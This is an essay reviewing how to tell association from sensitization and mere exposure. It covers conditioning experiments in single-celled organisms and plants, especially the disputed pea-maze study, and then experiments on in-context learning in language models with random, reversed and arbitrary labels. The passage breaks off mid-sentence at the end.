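In 1994, Hinkle and Wood tested whether escaping from a tube strengthens the movement that led to escape in Stentor. They made some cells escape through the upper end. If escape had this effect, these cells should have swum upwards more often. Instead, they swam downwards more often, as cells do when the exit is at the bottom. The increase in downward swimming did not depend on whether it led to escape, so faster escape through a lower exit is not good evidence of association.

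Hinkle and Wood's result doesn't prove that French's Paramecium was doing the same thing, because they used a different organism, and one species is a poor guide to another, as the failed attempt to replicate Jennings showed. But anyone who wants to cite French's result as evidence of learning now has to repeat the experiment with the exit at the top.

### Vibration and shock

The Mankato group had trouble identifying the relevant stimuli in the tube experiments, so they turned to classical conditioning, where the experimenter controls both stimuli. *Classical conditioning in paramecia* (Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, 1979) reports six experiments that come closer than any others here to meeting Rescorla's standard.

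The researchers drew a single *Paramecium caudatum* into a glass tube 10 millimetres long, put an electrode in each end and mounted the tube on a loudspeaker. On each trial the speaker vibrated for four seconds, and the cell received a shock during the last two. Shocks always made the cells jerk backwards and spin. The researchers counted any jerk or spin during the first two seconds, before the shock, as a conditioned response.

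In the first experiment, with 40 cells, responses levelled off at about 40 per cent, and the increase was not statistically significant at one of the three vibration frequencies. The later experiments produced stronger conditioning.

The second experiment included an unpaired control. Ten cells got the vibration and shock together, while another ten got each shock seven seconds after a vibration had ended. Hennessey and colleagues gave every cell a score that was positive if its responses became more frequent over the ten trials. The paired cells averaged 0.70. The unpaired cells averaged −0.11 for responses to the vibration and 0.11 for movements in the two seconds before a shock. Neither unpaired score differed significantly from zero.

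To address Rescorla's worry about learned safety, Hennessey and colleagues gave a third group ten unpaired trials and then ten paired ones. These cells also came to respond to the vibration, which they took as indirect evidence that the cells had not learned to treat it as a safety signal. The argument is weak, because learned safety might slow later conditioning without preventing it. These cells' average score was 0.39, lower than that of the cells given paired trials from the start.

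The truly random control is more convincing. Fifteen cells received 14 vibrations, each with a shock, at irregular intervals. Another fifteen received the same number of vibrations and shocks on two independent random schedules. The paired cells responded to the vibration substantially more often, both during training and in ten later trials without shocks. Both groups received the same number of shocks, so sensitization can't easily explain the difference. Neither can chemical changes in the fluid, which critics had suggested to explain some earlier conditioning results in Paramecium.

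In the last experiment, each of 20 cells served as its own control. The researchers alternated vibrations of 300 and 500 hertz and paired only one of them with shocks. Average scores were 0.36 for the paired frequency and very close to zero for the unpaired one. The unpaired vibration always came one trial after a shock, while the paired vibration came two trials after the previous shock. If the shocks had only made the cells more excitable for a while, the cells should have responded more to the unpaired vibration. The cells might have tracked the alternation without distinguishing the frequencies, but that would not be sensitization either.

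*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes sensitization and pseudoconditioning as not ruled out by Hennessey and colleagues' work. That is hard to reconcile with their unpaired, random and two-frequency controls, which they designed to rule out both explanations.

Better reasons for caution are that the groups contained only five to twenty cells and that the two-frequency result only just reached statistical significance. The experimenters also scored the response, a brief movement, by eye and found it harder to see at the higher frequencies, although a second scoring from videotape agreed with the first. Gershman and colleagues note that studies using shock or heat in Paramecium have produced inconsistent results. Even so, this is the best evidence among these experiments that a single cell can learn an association, and an independent replication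 would make it much stronger.

### Amoebae in an electric field

A conditioned stimulus (CS) is normally something the organism ignores before training. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) instead used a strong electric field, which already produced a strong response, and tried to reverse that response. *Amoeba proteus* crawls towards the negative electrode, or cathode, in such a field, and all 50 cells in their first test did so. The cells also tend to crawl towards a peptide that bacteria secrete, which may indicate food. In a test of another 50 cells, 86 per cent moved towards the peptide.

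For training, the researchers presented both stimuli for 30 minutes, with the peptide at the anode (the positive electrode), so that the two stimuli attracted the cells in opposite directions. Of 180 cells, 53 per cent went towards the anode. The researchers kept 85 of these in plain fluid for five minutes, then put them in a chamber that had never contained the peptide. With only the electric field on, 82 per cent moved towards the anode. The researchers then retested 50 cells with the field reversed, and 58 per cent still went towards the anode, which was now on the other side, so the cells were not just returning to the same place.

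The clean chamber avoids the problem of leftover food in the dish. Other tests ruled out either stimulus alone as the cause. After at least 30 minutes with the peptide but no field, all 50 cells moved towards the cathode when the field came on. Another 25 cells had two sessions in the field without the peptide, and all moved towards the cathode both times.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested for conditioning only in cells that had moved towards the anode during training. If 53 per cent of cells did so and 82 per cent of those moved towards it again when tested, about 43 per cent of all the cells showed the effect. Selection alone is unlikely to have produced this result, because no cell in the single-stimulus controls moved towards the anode in an electric field. They also retested 25 cells that had moved to the cathode during training, and all 25 went there again.

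The experiment lacks a full unpaired or random control, because the researchers did not train any cells with the two stimuli at separate times and then test them in the field. The 50 cells that had the peptide first come closest, but their only session in the field was the test. The field and the peptide together may disrupt how an amoeba responds to electric fields, without the cell linking the anode to food. The researchers consider a similar explanation, in which the peptide causes some cells to migrate towards the anode instead of the cathode.

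One way to test this would be to train cells in the field with the peptide spread evenly through the fluid. The cells would then get both stimuli at once, but the peptide would not be associated with either electrode. If they later moved towards the anode as often as before, a learned link between the anode and food could not explain it.

De la Fuente and colleagues repeated the training with a related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*. Of 160 cells, 39 per cent went towards the anode, and 71 per cent of those did so again without the peptide. This makes a chance result less likely, but the control is still missing. The researchers accept that they can't strictly call the result Pavlovian conditioning without complete controls, and their data support that statement rather than their claim that the cells changed their behaviour "exclusively by associative conditioning".

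### Weak and strong taps in Stentor

In 2026 Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman posted a preprint on bioRxiv, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes their procedure. They let a few dozen cells settle in dishes for several hours, then tapped the dishes from below. In the conditioning experiment, they gave a weak tap one second before a strong one and repeated the pair every 45 seconds, roughly the time a contracted cell takes to stretch out again.

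The weak tap produced a modest response at first. More cells contracted at it over about the first ten pairs, and then the response gradually declined. Gershman told Refractor that the result suggests individual cells can "implement non-trivial learning algorithms".

The dual-process theory of habituation also predicts a rise followed by a fall, even if the cells form no association. The strong taps would make the cells more excitable, so more of them would contract at the weak tap. As the taps continued, habituation would overtake this effect and the response would fall. Sensitization is a more obvious worry here than in the experiments with vibration and shock, because the CS and US are two strengths of the same stimulus.

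For comparison, Refractor describes a series of repeated taps, to which fewer and fewer cells responded. This suggests that repetition alone doesn't cause the rise, but not that the rise depends on the weak tap predicting the strong one. Refractor mentions no unpaired or random control, so the experiment as described doesn't rule out sensitization.

Such a control is difficult to design for Stentor. A cell that contracts at a strong tap can't contract again until it has stretched out. If the strong tap came halfway through the 45-second gap, many cells would still be partly contracted when the next weak tap arrived. They would respond less than the paired cells for a purely mechanical reason, and the experimenter might mistake the difference for conditioning. McGivernLab's *Events* page lists a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh whose organisers regard it as unresolved whether methods developed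 for animals can be applied straightforwardly to microorganisms.

Longer gaps would solve the mechanical problem. Suppose every cell gets a weak tap every three minutes. The strong tap follows one second later in the paired group and 90 seconds later in the unpaired group, which leaves the unpaired cells another 90 seconds to stretch out before the next weak tap. Any excitement left over from the strong tap should be greater in the unpaired group, because the strong tap is more recent. If the paired cells still responded more to the weak tap, sensitization would be an unlikely explanation. A third group with randomly timed taps would check for learned safety, provided the researchers counted only cells that had fully stretched out. If the response to the weak tap rose and fell similarly in all three groups, there would be no reason to think the cells had learned an association.

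## Whether pea plants learn by association

Stentor contracts almost instantly, and an experimenter can test the same cell again a minute later. Most plants respond by growing, which takes hours and is hard to reverse. Early attempts to condition plants, mostly in the 1960s, relied largely on the quick leaf-folding of mimosa. In *Debunking a myth*, a sceptical review of claims about plant consciousness, Mallatt and colleagues (2020) report that the results were mixed and that nobody had replicated the positive ones.

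Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, used growth as the response. Pea seedlings grow towards blue light, so light served as the unconditioned stimulus (US). Moving air from a small fan served as the signal. In a pilot test with lights on both sides, 30 seedlings grew neither towards the fan nor away from it.

### A fan and a light in a forked pipe

Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped plastic pipe that forked 6.5 centimetres above its base. After about three days the seedling was close to the fork, where it would have to grow into one arm or the other.

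During those three days, each plant had three two-hour training sessions a day. The fan ran for the first 90 minutes of a session and the light for the last 60, so they overlapped by half an hour. The fan and the light were always on the same arm for one group and on opposite arms for the other. The researchers varied which arm they lit from session to session, so that only the fan reliably predicted where the light would appear.

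On the fourth day there was no light. Some plants from each group were exposed to the fan for three 90-minute periods, and the rest were left undisturbed. The next morning, the researchers recorded which arm each plant had grown into.

| Training | Fourth day | Grew into the arm lit last | Grew into the other arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm | Fan | 5 | 8 (62%) |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | Fan | 4 | 9 (69%) |
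| Fan and light on the same arm | Undisturbed | 10 | 0 |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | Undisturbed | 9 | 0 |

### Growing towards a light that has gone

With no light present, the undisturbed plants grew towards the place where it had last appeared. A stem that started bending during the final session might keep bending in the dark, or might already be leaning to one side when it reached the fork. Either could happen even if the plant had learned nothing about the fan.

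Gagliano and colleagues placed the fan so that it always predicted light in the arm that had not been lit last. If it had predicted light in the arm lit last, learning and leftover bending would both have led the plants there. For plants trained with fan and light together, the fan was therefore in the arm that had not been lit last. For plants trained with them apart, it was in the arm lit last.

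The results from the two kinds of training also rule out a simple attraction to moving air. Attraction would have drawn the first group away from the arm lit last and the second group into it, but most plants in both groups grew away from that arm.

The design does not rule out the possibility that the fan on the fourth day cancelled whatever was guiding plants to the arm lit last. If the plants then grew into either arm at random, about half would have ended up in the arm that the fan predicted. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) called this possibility "fan-induced amnesia". The pilot test could not detect it because both arms were lit.

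A second experiment repeated the procedure with another group of plants, and 11 of 18 grew into the predicted arm. The total across both experiments was 28 of 44, which is not far from an even split. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The published results are statistically significant because they compare these plants with the undisturbed ones, which all grew the other way. The evidence for learning therefore depends heavily on the undisturbed plants having no exceptions.

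The second experiment provides some evidence against disruption. Gagliano and colleagues shifted the daily cycle of light and temperature for two further groups, so that training fell partly or wholly in the plants' night. With a six-hour shift, both the tested and the undisturbed plants grew almost at random. With a twelve-hour shift, 70 per cent of the undisturbed plants grew into the arm lit last, and so did 12 of the 15 plants that had the fan blowing in the other arm, so the fan evidently did not randomize growth in that group. The researchers concluded that peas learn only during their day, but disruption could also depend on the time of day, and 15 plants is a small sample.

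### Markel's replication

Markel, a plant biologist at the University of California, Davis, kept the original maze dimensions, training schedule, temperature, humidity and light brightness. The main differences were a larger sample, a different pea variety, smaller growth chambers and stricter blinding.

In the original study, one experimenter scored the plants while the other, who had set up the test, wrote down the results. Markel removed the fans and lights, put the plants in random order and left the room. Someone with no other part in the experiment then scored them. A plant counted only if it had grown more than five millimetres into one arm and not at all into the other.

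Markel tested 320 seedlings in the same four groups as the original study and could include 203 in the results. Most of the others had grown into an arm before the fourth day or had still not reached one by the end of it. Among plants trained with the fan and light on the same arm, the 61 that had the fan on the fourth day did not differ significantly from the 60 left undisturbed (p = 0.34). Among plants trained with the fan and light on opposite arms, the 42 that had the fan also did not differ significantly from the 40 left undisturbed (p = 0.39).

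The baseline also failed to replicate. Undisturbed plants grew into the arm lit last only slightly more often than the other arm, and the difference was statistically significant in just one of the two groups. Another 27 plants, trained with a moving light and no fan, showed no significant preference. In the original experiments, all 29 undisturbed plants trained during their normal day had grown into the arm lit last. If the true rate were 60 per cent, all 29 would do so less than once in a million attempts, so something other than luck must have differed between the two laboratories.

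Learning is harder to detect if undisturbed plants do not reliably grow towards the arm lit last. In the original study, 64 per cent of plants with the fan grew away from that arm, compared with none of the undisturbed plants. If 40 per cent of undisturbed plants also grow away from it, the gap falls from 64 points to 24. An experiment with 60 plants per group would find a significant difference for a gap that size about seven times in ten, and one with 40 per group about half the time. Markel's results are therefore moderate evidence against a learning effect as large as the original study reported, provided that the seedlings could learn under the new conditions.

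Markel ran two extra groups partly to look for fan-induced amnesia. The results provide little evidence about it, because plants that already grow almost at random have no reliable preference for a fan to disrupt.

### Was the light still an effective stimulus?

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, the original team, argued that the new conditions made learning impossible. They wrote that an unconditioned stimulus must always produce its response, as food did in Pavlov's dogs, and in their view Markel's light did not.

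The objection is reasonable, because if an unconditioned stimulus has little effect, there is little for a signal to predict. But "invariably" is too strict, since the peptide in the amoeba experiments did not attract every cell either.

Markel had not directly tested whether the light was effective, though, because the undisturbed plants showed only where seedlings grew many hours after the light had gone out. Those plants may have responded poorly to light, or they may have bent towards it normally and lost the bend overnight. Only a poor response would make the light an ineffective unconditioned stimulus.

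Keeping the light on one arm throughout training would have helped to distinguish the two. Gagliano and colleagues had done this in a pilot test, and all ten seedlings grew towards the light. Markel agreed in correspondence with the reviewers that the replication should have included this condition. An early attempt had produced unreliable data because of technical problems, and Markel had not repeated it.

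Gagliano and colleagues suspected that stray light had affected Markel's experiment. They had spaced their own mazes about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room of 5.3 square metres, while Markel had packed the mazes into a cabinet of 1.5 square metres. Light leaking from neighbouring mazes or reflecting off the cabinet walls might have reached Markel's seedlings from several directions.

Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, replied that nearly all the light reaching a seedling came from inside its own maze, and that stray light was present only when this stronger light was also on. After adjusting photographs of the two set-ups to make them comparable, Markel attributed most of the apparent difference in background light to the cameras, but conceded that the closer spacing had increased it. Photographs are a poor way to measure light, and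 a light meter placed in the unlit arm could settle this point.

Markel also questioned the original baseline. Most experiments on bending towards light shine it from one side for three hours or more, and seedlings of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after one hour. In the maze, the light also comes mostly from above, which should weaken the response. Pea shoots circle as they grow, so a slight bend could easily disappear before the plant reaches the fork.

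This argument fits the second original experiment better than the first. In the first experiment, the last two sessions lit the same arm, so the plants had two hours of light from that side. In the second, the final sessions alternated, yet all ten undisturbed plants in the daytime group grew into the arm lit last.

Cvrčková and Konrádová (2022), in *Associative learning in plants*, point to a difference in lighting that neither side had mentioned. Before training, the original seedlings grew under white fluorescent lamps, while Markel's grew under red and blue LEDs, which lacked several other colours that plants detect. Early lighting can affect a plant's later growth and its responses to other stimuli. They also think the change of pea variety could matter, since a single mutation can greatly alter how a plant responds to light.

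Stray light, early lighting and pea variety are the differences most worth testing, because each could plausibly weaken growth towards the arm lit last. Markel's fans were rated at twice the speed of the original ones, but that can't explain the weak baseline, because plants that never had a fan showed it too. Cvrčková and Konrádová add that if learning disappears with modest changes in growing conditions, it may not matter much to plants in nature.

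### Watching the plants

An opaque pipe hides what the plant does between the start of the test and the next morning. A seedling could already be leaning into one arm before the fan starts, or its circling tip could happen to be on one side when it reaches the fork, and either would look like a choice. Paco Calvo's laboratory at the University of Murcia argued that these mazes make it impossible to tell whether the plants learned. It planned a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, using time-lapse photography and the original team's seeds.

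That project ran from 2018 to 2022, but it has not settled the question. In *A case study of learning in plants* (2023), Aditya Ponkshe, Calvo and colleagues described 11 problems they met in trying to replicate the experiment, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. In August 2026, FORRT's database of replications listed only Markel's failed attempt to replicate *Learning by Association in Plants*.

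Researchers can test each seedling only once, because it responds by growing into one arm and can't go back to the fork. Hennessey and colleagues, by contrast, could test the same Paramecium many times.

Growth also determines which plants are counted, because only those that reach an arm in time are included. If the fan slowed growth, for example, fewer slow plants would be included, and the remaining sample would differ from the undisturbed one. This does not seem to have happened in Markel's experiment, where 64 per cent of the plants with the fan and 63 per cent of the undisturbed plants were counted. Gagliano and colleagues did not report how many plants they excluded.

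Blinding matters less here than it would if the response were hard to see. Only two of Markel's plants grew into both arms, so it is usually obvious which arm a plant grew into. Biased scoring is therefore unlikely to explain why all 29 undisturbed plants in the original study grew the same way. Using an independent scorer would still be an easy precaution.

A new experiment should first establish that undisturbed plants reliably grow into the arm lit last. It should then add Rescorla's random control, in which the fan's position would not predict the light's. On the fourth day, the fan would blow in the arm that had not been lit last. If the control plants still grew into the arm lit last while trained plants grew away from it, disruption could not explain the difference. If both groups split about evenly, the training would have had no effect.

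### Strawberries, thale cress and tomatoes

Another study that used growth as the response had mixed results. Latzel and Münzbergová trained wild strawberries with nutrients in either sunny or shady patches. Mallatt and colleagues point out that plants trained in the sun later put more biomass into sunny patches, but not more shoots, while plants trained in the shade tended to show the reverse. They conclude that classical conditioning in plants is unproven, but Farkas and Dobránszki (2024), in *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, count the pea experiment as a demonstration of it.

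In *Sound as a stimulus in associative learning for heat stress in Arabidopsis*, Bhandawat and colleagues (2020) measured gene activity instead of growth. They exposed thale cress to music and heat together for five days. On the sixth day they played the music alone, and all the heat-responsive genes they measured became more active. They acknowledged that the music might have had this effect without having been paired with heat.

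In *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025) trained tomato plants in a single session. They exposed the plants to five minutes of ultrasound, then immediately watered them with a solution that simulates drought. Five days later, some of the plants got one of the two treatments again.

Two genes that normally respond to drought now responded to ultrasound, and one that normally responds to ultrasound now responded to drought. A fourth gene showed no such effect, and the researchers found no association in any of the four when they waited ten days instead of five. They measured only three plants per condition. For the gene that came to respond to drought, drought was supposed to signal ultrasound but had come after it.

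Farkas and colleagues chose genes that initially responded to one treatment but not the other, so a shared stress response is not an obvious explanation. But the first drought might have made the drought genes more responsive to any later stress, which would be sensitization. The researchers did not compare the trained plants with plants exposed to drought alone at first and ultrasound five days later. If the drought genes responded to ultrasound in those plants too, the original pairing would not be needed to explain the result.

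## Telling association from mere exposure in a prompt

Farkas and colleagues would have had to grow more plants to add the missing control to the tomato experiment, but an experimenter can separate two items in a prompt by moving a few words. A frozen model also starts every prompt in the same state, so the experimenter can use it in every group without carryover from earlier tests.

These prompts contain worked examples, each pairing an input with a label. The input corresponds to the conditioned stimulus and the label to the unconditioned one. The match is loose, because giving a model a label is unlike feeding or shocking a cell, but in both cases the experimenter needs to know whether the pairing caused the change in behavior.

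### One prompt in four versions

Suppose a prompt contains four remarks about a café, along with the labels "good" and "bad", and ends with "Stale cake:". The experimenter compares the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word.

| Version | Text before "Stale cake:" | Label favoured by exposure alone | Label favoured by association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | Warm bread: good. Cold soup: bad. Lovely terrace: good. Burnt fish: bad. | Neither | "bad" |
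| Random pairs | Warm bread: good. Cold soup: good. Lovely terrace: bad. Burnt fish: bad. | Neither | Neither |
| Separate lists | Warm bread. Cold soup. Lovely terrace. Burnt fish. Good, good, bad, bad. | Neither | Neither |
| Reversed pairs | Warm bread: bad. Cold soup: good. Lovely terrace: bad. Burnt fish: good. | Neither | "good" |

All four versions contain the same remarks and two copies of each label. If exposure worked like sensitization, the examples would make both labels more probable, and to the same degree in every version. An association would depend on the contingency, which here is the share of complaints labelled "bad" minus the share of compliments labelled "bad". This is 1 for the correct pairs, 0 for the random pairs and −1 for the reversed pairs. The separate lists contain no pairs, provided that the labels and remarks are in different orders. If the orders matched,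 a model could pair them by position.

A language model has already learned from its training text to link "bad" with complaints. That link would favour "bad" in all four versions, so the correct pairs can't show whether the model formed an association in the prompt. The reversed pairs test for this, as do arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

When remarks and labels are paired at random, a label still follows every colon, so a model could pick up that "good" or "bad" comes after a colon without linking either word to any kind of remark. Listing the remarks and labels separately removes that regularity.

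The order of the examples matters too. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that one correctly labelled example alongside seven misleading ones could raise accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent if it came last, but had no effect if it came first. Experimenters therefore have to average over many orders, or they may mistake the effect of the most recent label for a learned association.

Random labels can form a pattern by chance, as in Rescorla's random control. With eight remarks of each kind, nearly half of all random assignments produce a contingency of at least 0.25, positive or negative. These chance contingencies average out over many prompts but can mislead in a single one.

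### Random labels and prior knowledge

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones on 26 datasets. They tested six models of up to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, usually with 16 examples per prompt. The random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. In a further test with two of the models, labels that were always wrong preserved at least 92 per cent of the benefit of correct examples in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10 per cent.

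Most of the improvement appeared without the correct pairing of inputs and labels, which resembles pseudoconditioning. But general excitability can't explain the improvement, because the content of the examples mattered. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated text, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from inputs in the usual way. The models seem to have used the examples to identify the task, having already learned the link between inputs and labels in training.

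Despite this result, these models may have been able to form an association. If prior knowledge already favours "bad" for stale cake, a correct pairing can add little, and accuracy may hardly change even if the model has registered the pairing.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two possibilities. They defined task recognition as prediction that uses the inputs and labels in the examples but ignores which went with which:

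p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new input, y is its predicted label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and labels in the examples. The right-hand side describes the separate lists, although Pan and colleagues tested task recognition with random labels instead. To test task learning, which means picking up a new mapping from the pairs, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and reassigned these for every prompt, so that prior knowledge could not help.

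Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels was above chance even for models of 350 million parameters, but it barely improved with larger models or more examples. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the usual ones. A test that used only random labels would therefore miss the models' ability to learn new labels from examples.

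Pan and colleagues caution that a model might still handle arbitrary labels by mapping the pattern onto a concept from training, for example by taking "Foo" to mean "positive". The model would still be forming an association in the prompt, but a simpler one than learning a new category of remark would require.

The two abilities also seem to compete during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found this competition in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and found that the stronger it was, the worse models tended to perform when given examples.

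### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Reversed labels are a harder test because the association has to overcome prior knowledge. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversal perfectly would get 0 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent with correct examples and 22.5 per cent with reversed ones, so it followed the reversal about three times in four. Mere exposure can't explain the drop, because both sets of examples contained the same labels.

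Smaller models mostly kept to their prior knowledge, and GPT-3's accuracy fell only to chance. A model can score at chance even when the pairing has had an effect. If it scores 75 per cent with random labels and 50 per cent with reversed ones, the reversed pairs have cancelled its prior preference without overcoming it.

Training models to follow instructions had mixed effects. Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM trained this way, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar". When every label was reversed, a model that followed the examples would score below chance against the original labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, but Flan-PaLM's was never significantly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the training had strengthened prior knowledge more than the ability to pick up new mappings. Failure on reversed labels is therefore weak evidence that a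 model cannot form associations.

Experiments with other models also found that examples in the prompt can only partly overcome prior knowledge. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did worse with reversed labels, even with the most examples tested. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted reversed labels for financial news but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

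Results from late 2025 appear to disagree about whether small models can learn reversed labels from a prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot, and *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe difficulty with reversed yes-or-no answers unless the weights are trained further. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that transformers, state-space models and hybrids all picked up reversed labels, including models of only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. The results may differ partly because the papers use different standards for success, since a small model can shift towards the reversed labels, and so improve when scored against them, while still preferring the original ones.

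The clearest evidence of association comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026). The study used the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar" in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and measured the log odds of the correct label against the other. Swapping the labels throughout the examples shifted the log odds by 4.9 to 7.2, enough to reverse the answer and, at the largest shift, to change the odds by a factor of about 1,300.

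Exchanging the labels also changes which label came last, so Gao and Gao ran another test that left every label in place. They replaced one remark with a remark of the opposite kind, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint instead of a compliment. In prompts with six examples, this shifted the log odds by 2.87, about an 18-fold change in the odds. Replacing a remark with another of the same kind and length shifted them by only 0.08. Because the labels and their order stayed the same, neither exposure to the labels nor recency can explain the difference. In a Llama model, a similar replacement shifted the log odds by only 0.23.

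Gao and Gao also traced how the pairing affects the answer. The numbers the model computes at each label token encode both the label and the kind of remark before it. About ninety attention heads at the end of the prompt compare the new remark with those kinds and copy the labels that follow matching remarks. These heads work like the induction heads that continue repeated text, except that they match a kind of remark instead of an exact word.

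This retrieval depends on at least one label being repeated. When every label in the prompt was different, the heads mostly attended to the beginning of the text and the model showed no preference for any label. The same parts appeared in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in one family, and the larger models followed reversed labels more strongly. This ability, which Wei and colleagues had found only in very large models, is therefore detectable in much smaller recent ones.

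### Words that become likelier because they have occurred

In the café example, exposure should make "good" and "bad" more probable regardless of the pairing. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in *Llama See, Llama Do* and called it contextual entrainment. They put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes. The word became more probable as the answer, although nothing had connected it with mangoes or colours. Distracting words generally started with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and exposure could raise these 10- to 100-fold.

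Entrainment is the closest equivalent of sensitization in a prompt, because one unpaired exposure is enough to produce it. But entrainment raises the probability of the particular words that have occurred, whereas sensitization is general. The size of the entrainment effect also depends on meaning. A false statement such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of its last word more than a true one did, even when the next question was about Greece.

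Entrainment probably arises in training because raising the probability of earlier words helps a model predict ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again.

Niu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible and, for questions about capital cities, found 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. In the unmodified model, the distracting word ranked about 38th among possible next words. Switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, not far from its rank of 1,757th without the distracting text. Yet scores on tasks learned from examples in the prompt, such as translation and spelling correction, fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

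That suggests exposure and the use of examples depend on partly different heads. However, a model can already translate and spell, so these tasks may require only task recognition. To show that association also still works, an experimenter would need to switch off the same heads in a prompt with arbitrary labels.

The effect of exposure can be stronger in larger models. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Including a random word in the prompt raised that word's score as the next word by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. These increases multiply its odds, relative to a word whose score stays the same, by about 2.3 and 7. False statements about the question had less influence in larger models, and the increase they produced fell from 9.69 to 2.30.

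The trend is different for whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that a sentence in the prompt became more probable as an answer in every setting they examined. The increase mostly shrank slightly with model size, and it persisted in models trained to follow instructions. Switching off 2 to 4 per cent of the attention heads roughly halved it. This is a less pure test of exposure, because once a model has begun to repeat a sentence, induction heads can copy the rest.

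Exposure to labels can also determine which words a model treats as possible answers. In Liu's main experiment, six small models had to say whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12 per cent or less, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. If every example has the same label, a model has no contrast from which to learn which descriptions that label fits.

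Liu then assigned five nonsense words as labels at random. The models gave those words a combined 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Because the labels had no consistent link to the descriptions, this result can't reflect an association between the two. Liu's argument that varied nonsense should be uninformative to a system that infers the task from examples seems too strong, because eight nonsense words after eight delimiters are good evidence that another one is coming.

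The models may therefore have associated the position after the delimiter with a set of words. That would be a real regularity, but not the one the task is supposed to teach. In another test, examples labelled "very positive" or "very negative" made "very" the most probable next word, while examples labelled "positive" did not. Listing the nonsense words separately, before a set of unlabelled descriptions, would show how much of the effect depends on position. If the effect stayed the same, exposure to the words would be enough to produce it.

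### De Wynter's formal definition and experiments

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, approached the question through learning theory. The argument uses a version of "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner f observes labelled examples drawn from a distribution P and has to classify new examples E drawn from a distribution Q. It has learned the task if its error rate is probably small:

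Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. De Wynter requires this to hold for any distribution Q over the same possible inputs, which is stricter than the usual definition, where a learner is tested on the same distribution it was trained on.

The definition doesn't restrict how the learner works, so f can be a frozen model together with the examples in its prompt. In-context adaptation therefore qualifies as learning whenever it meets the condition. But a model that had already learned the rule in training would also meet it, without using the examples. Because the definition concerns only success on new cases, the conditioning controls are needed to test what caused that success.

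De Wynter tested how far real models meet the condition, using four models, including GPT-4o, and nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, from prompts containing 0 to 100 examples. The inputs used little natural language, to limit how much the models could rely on prior knowledge. Five per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95 per cent.

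Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and was highest with 50 to 100. Averaged over the models, the best result was 94 per cent for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but 61 per cent for recognising a reversed string and 63 per cent for checking a route through a maze. A small conventional neural network trained on the zero-counting task reached 95 per cent, compared with an average of 80 per cent for the language models.

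Some of this improvement may come from exposure to the answer format. All but one of the tasks required a yes-or-no decision, and the test sets were balanced, so guessing should score about 50 per cent. With two examples and no instructions, accuracy averaged between 9 and 22 per cent on five tasks because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. In one maze task, accuracy without instructions rose from 9 per cent with two examples to 77 per cent with a hundred. Learning the format could explain the rise to about 50 per cent, but not the further rise to 77 per cent.

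De Wynter's changes to the prompt help to narrow down the cause:

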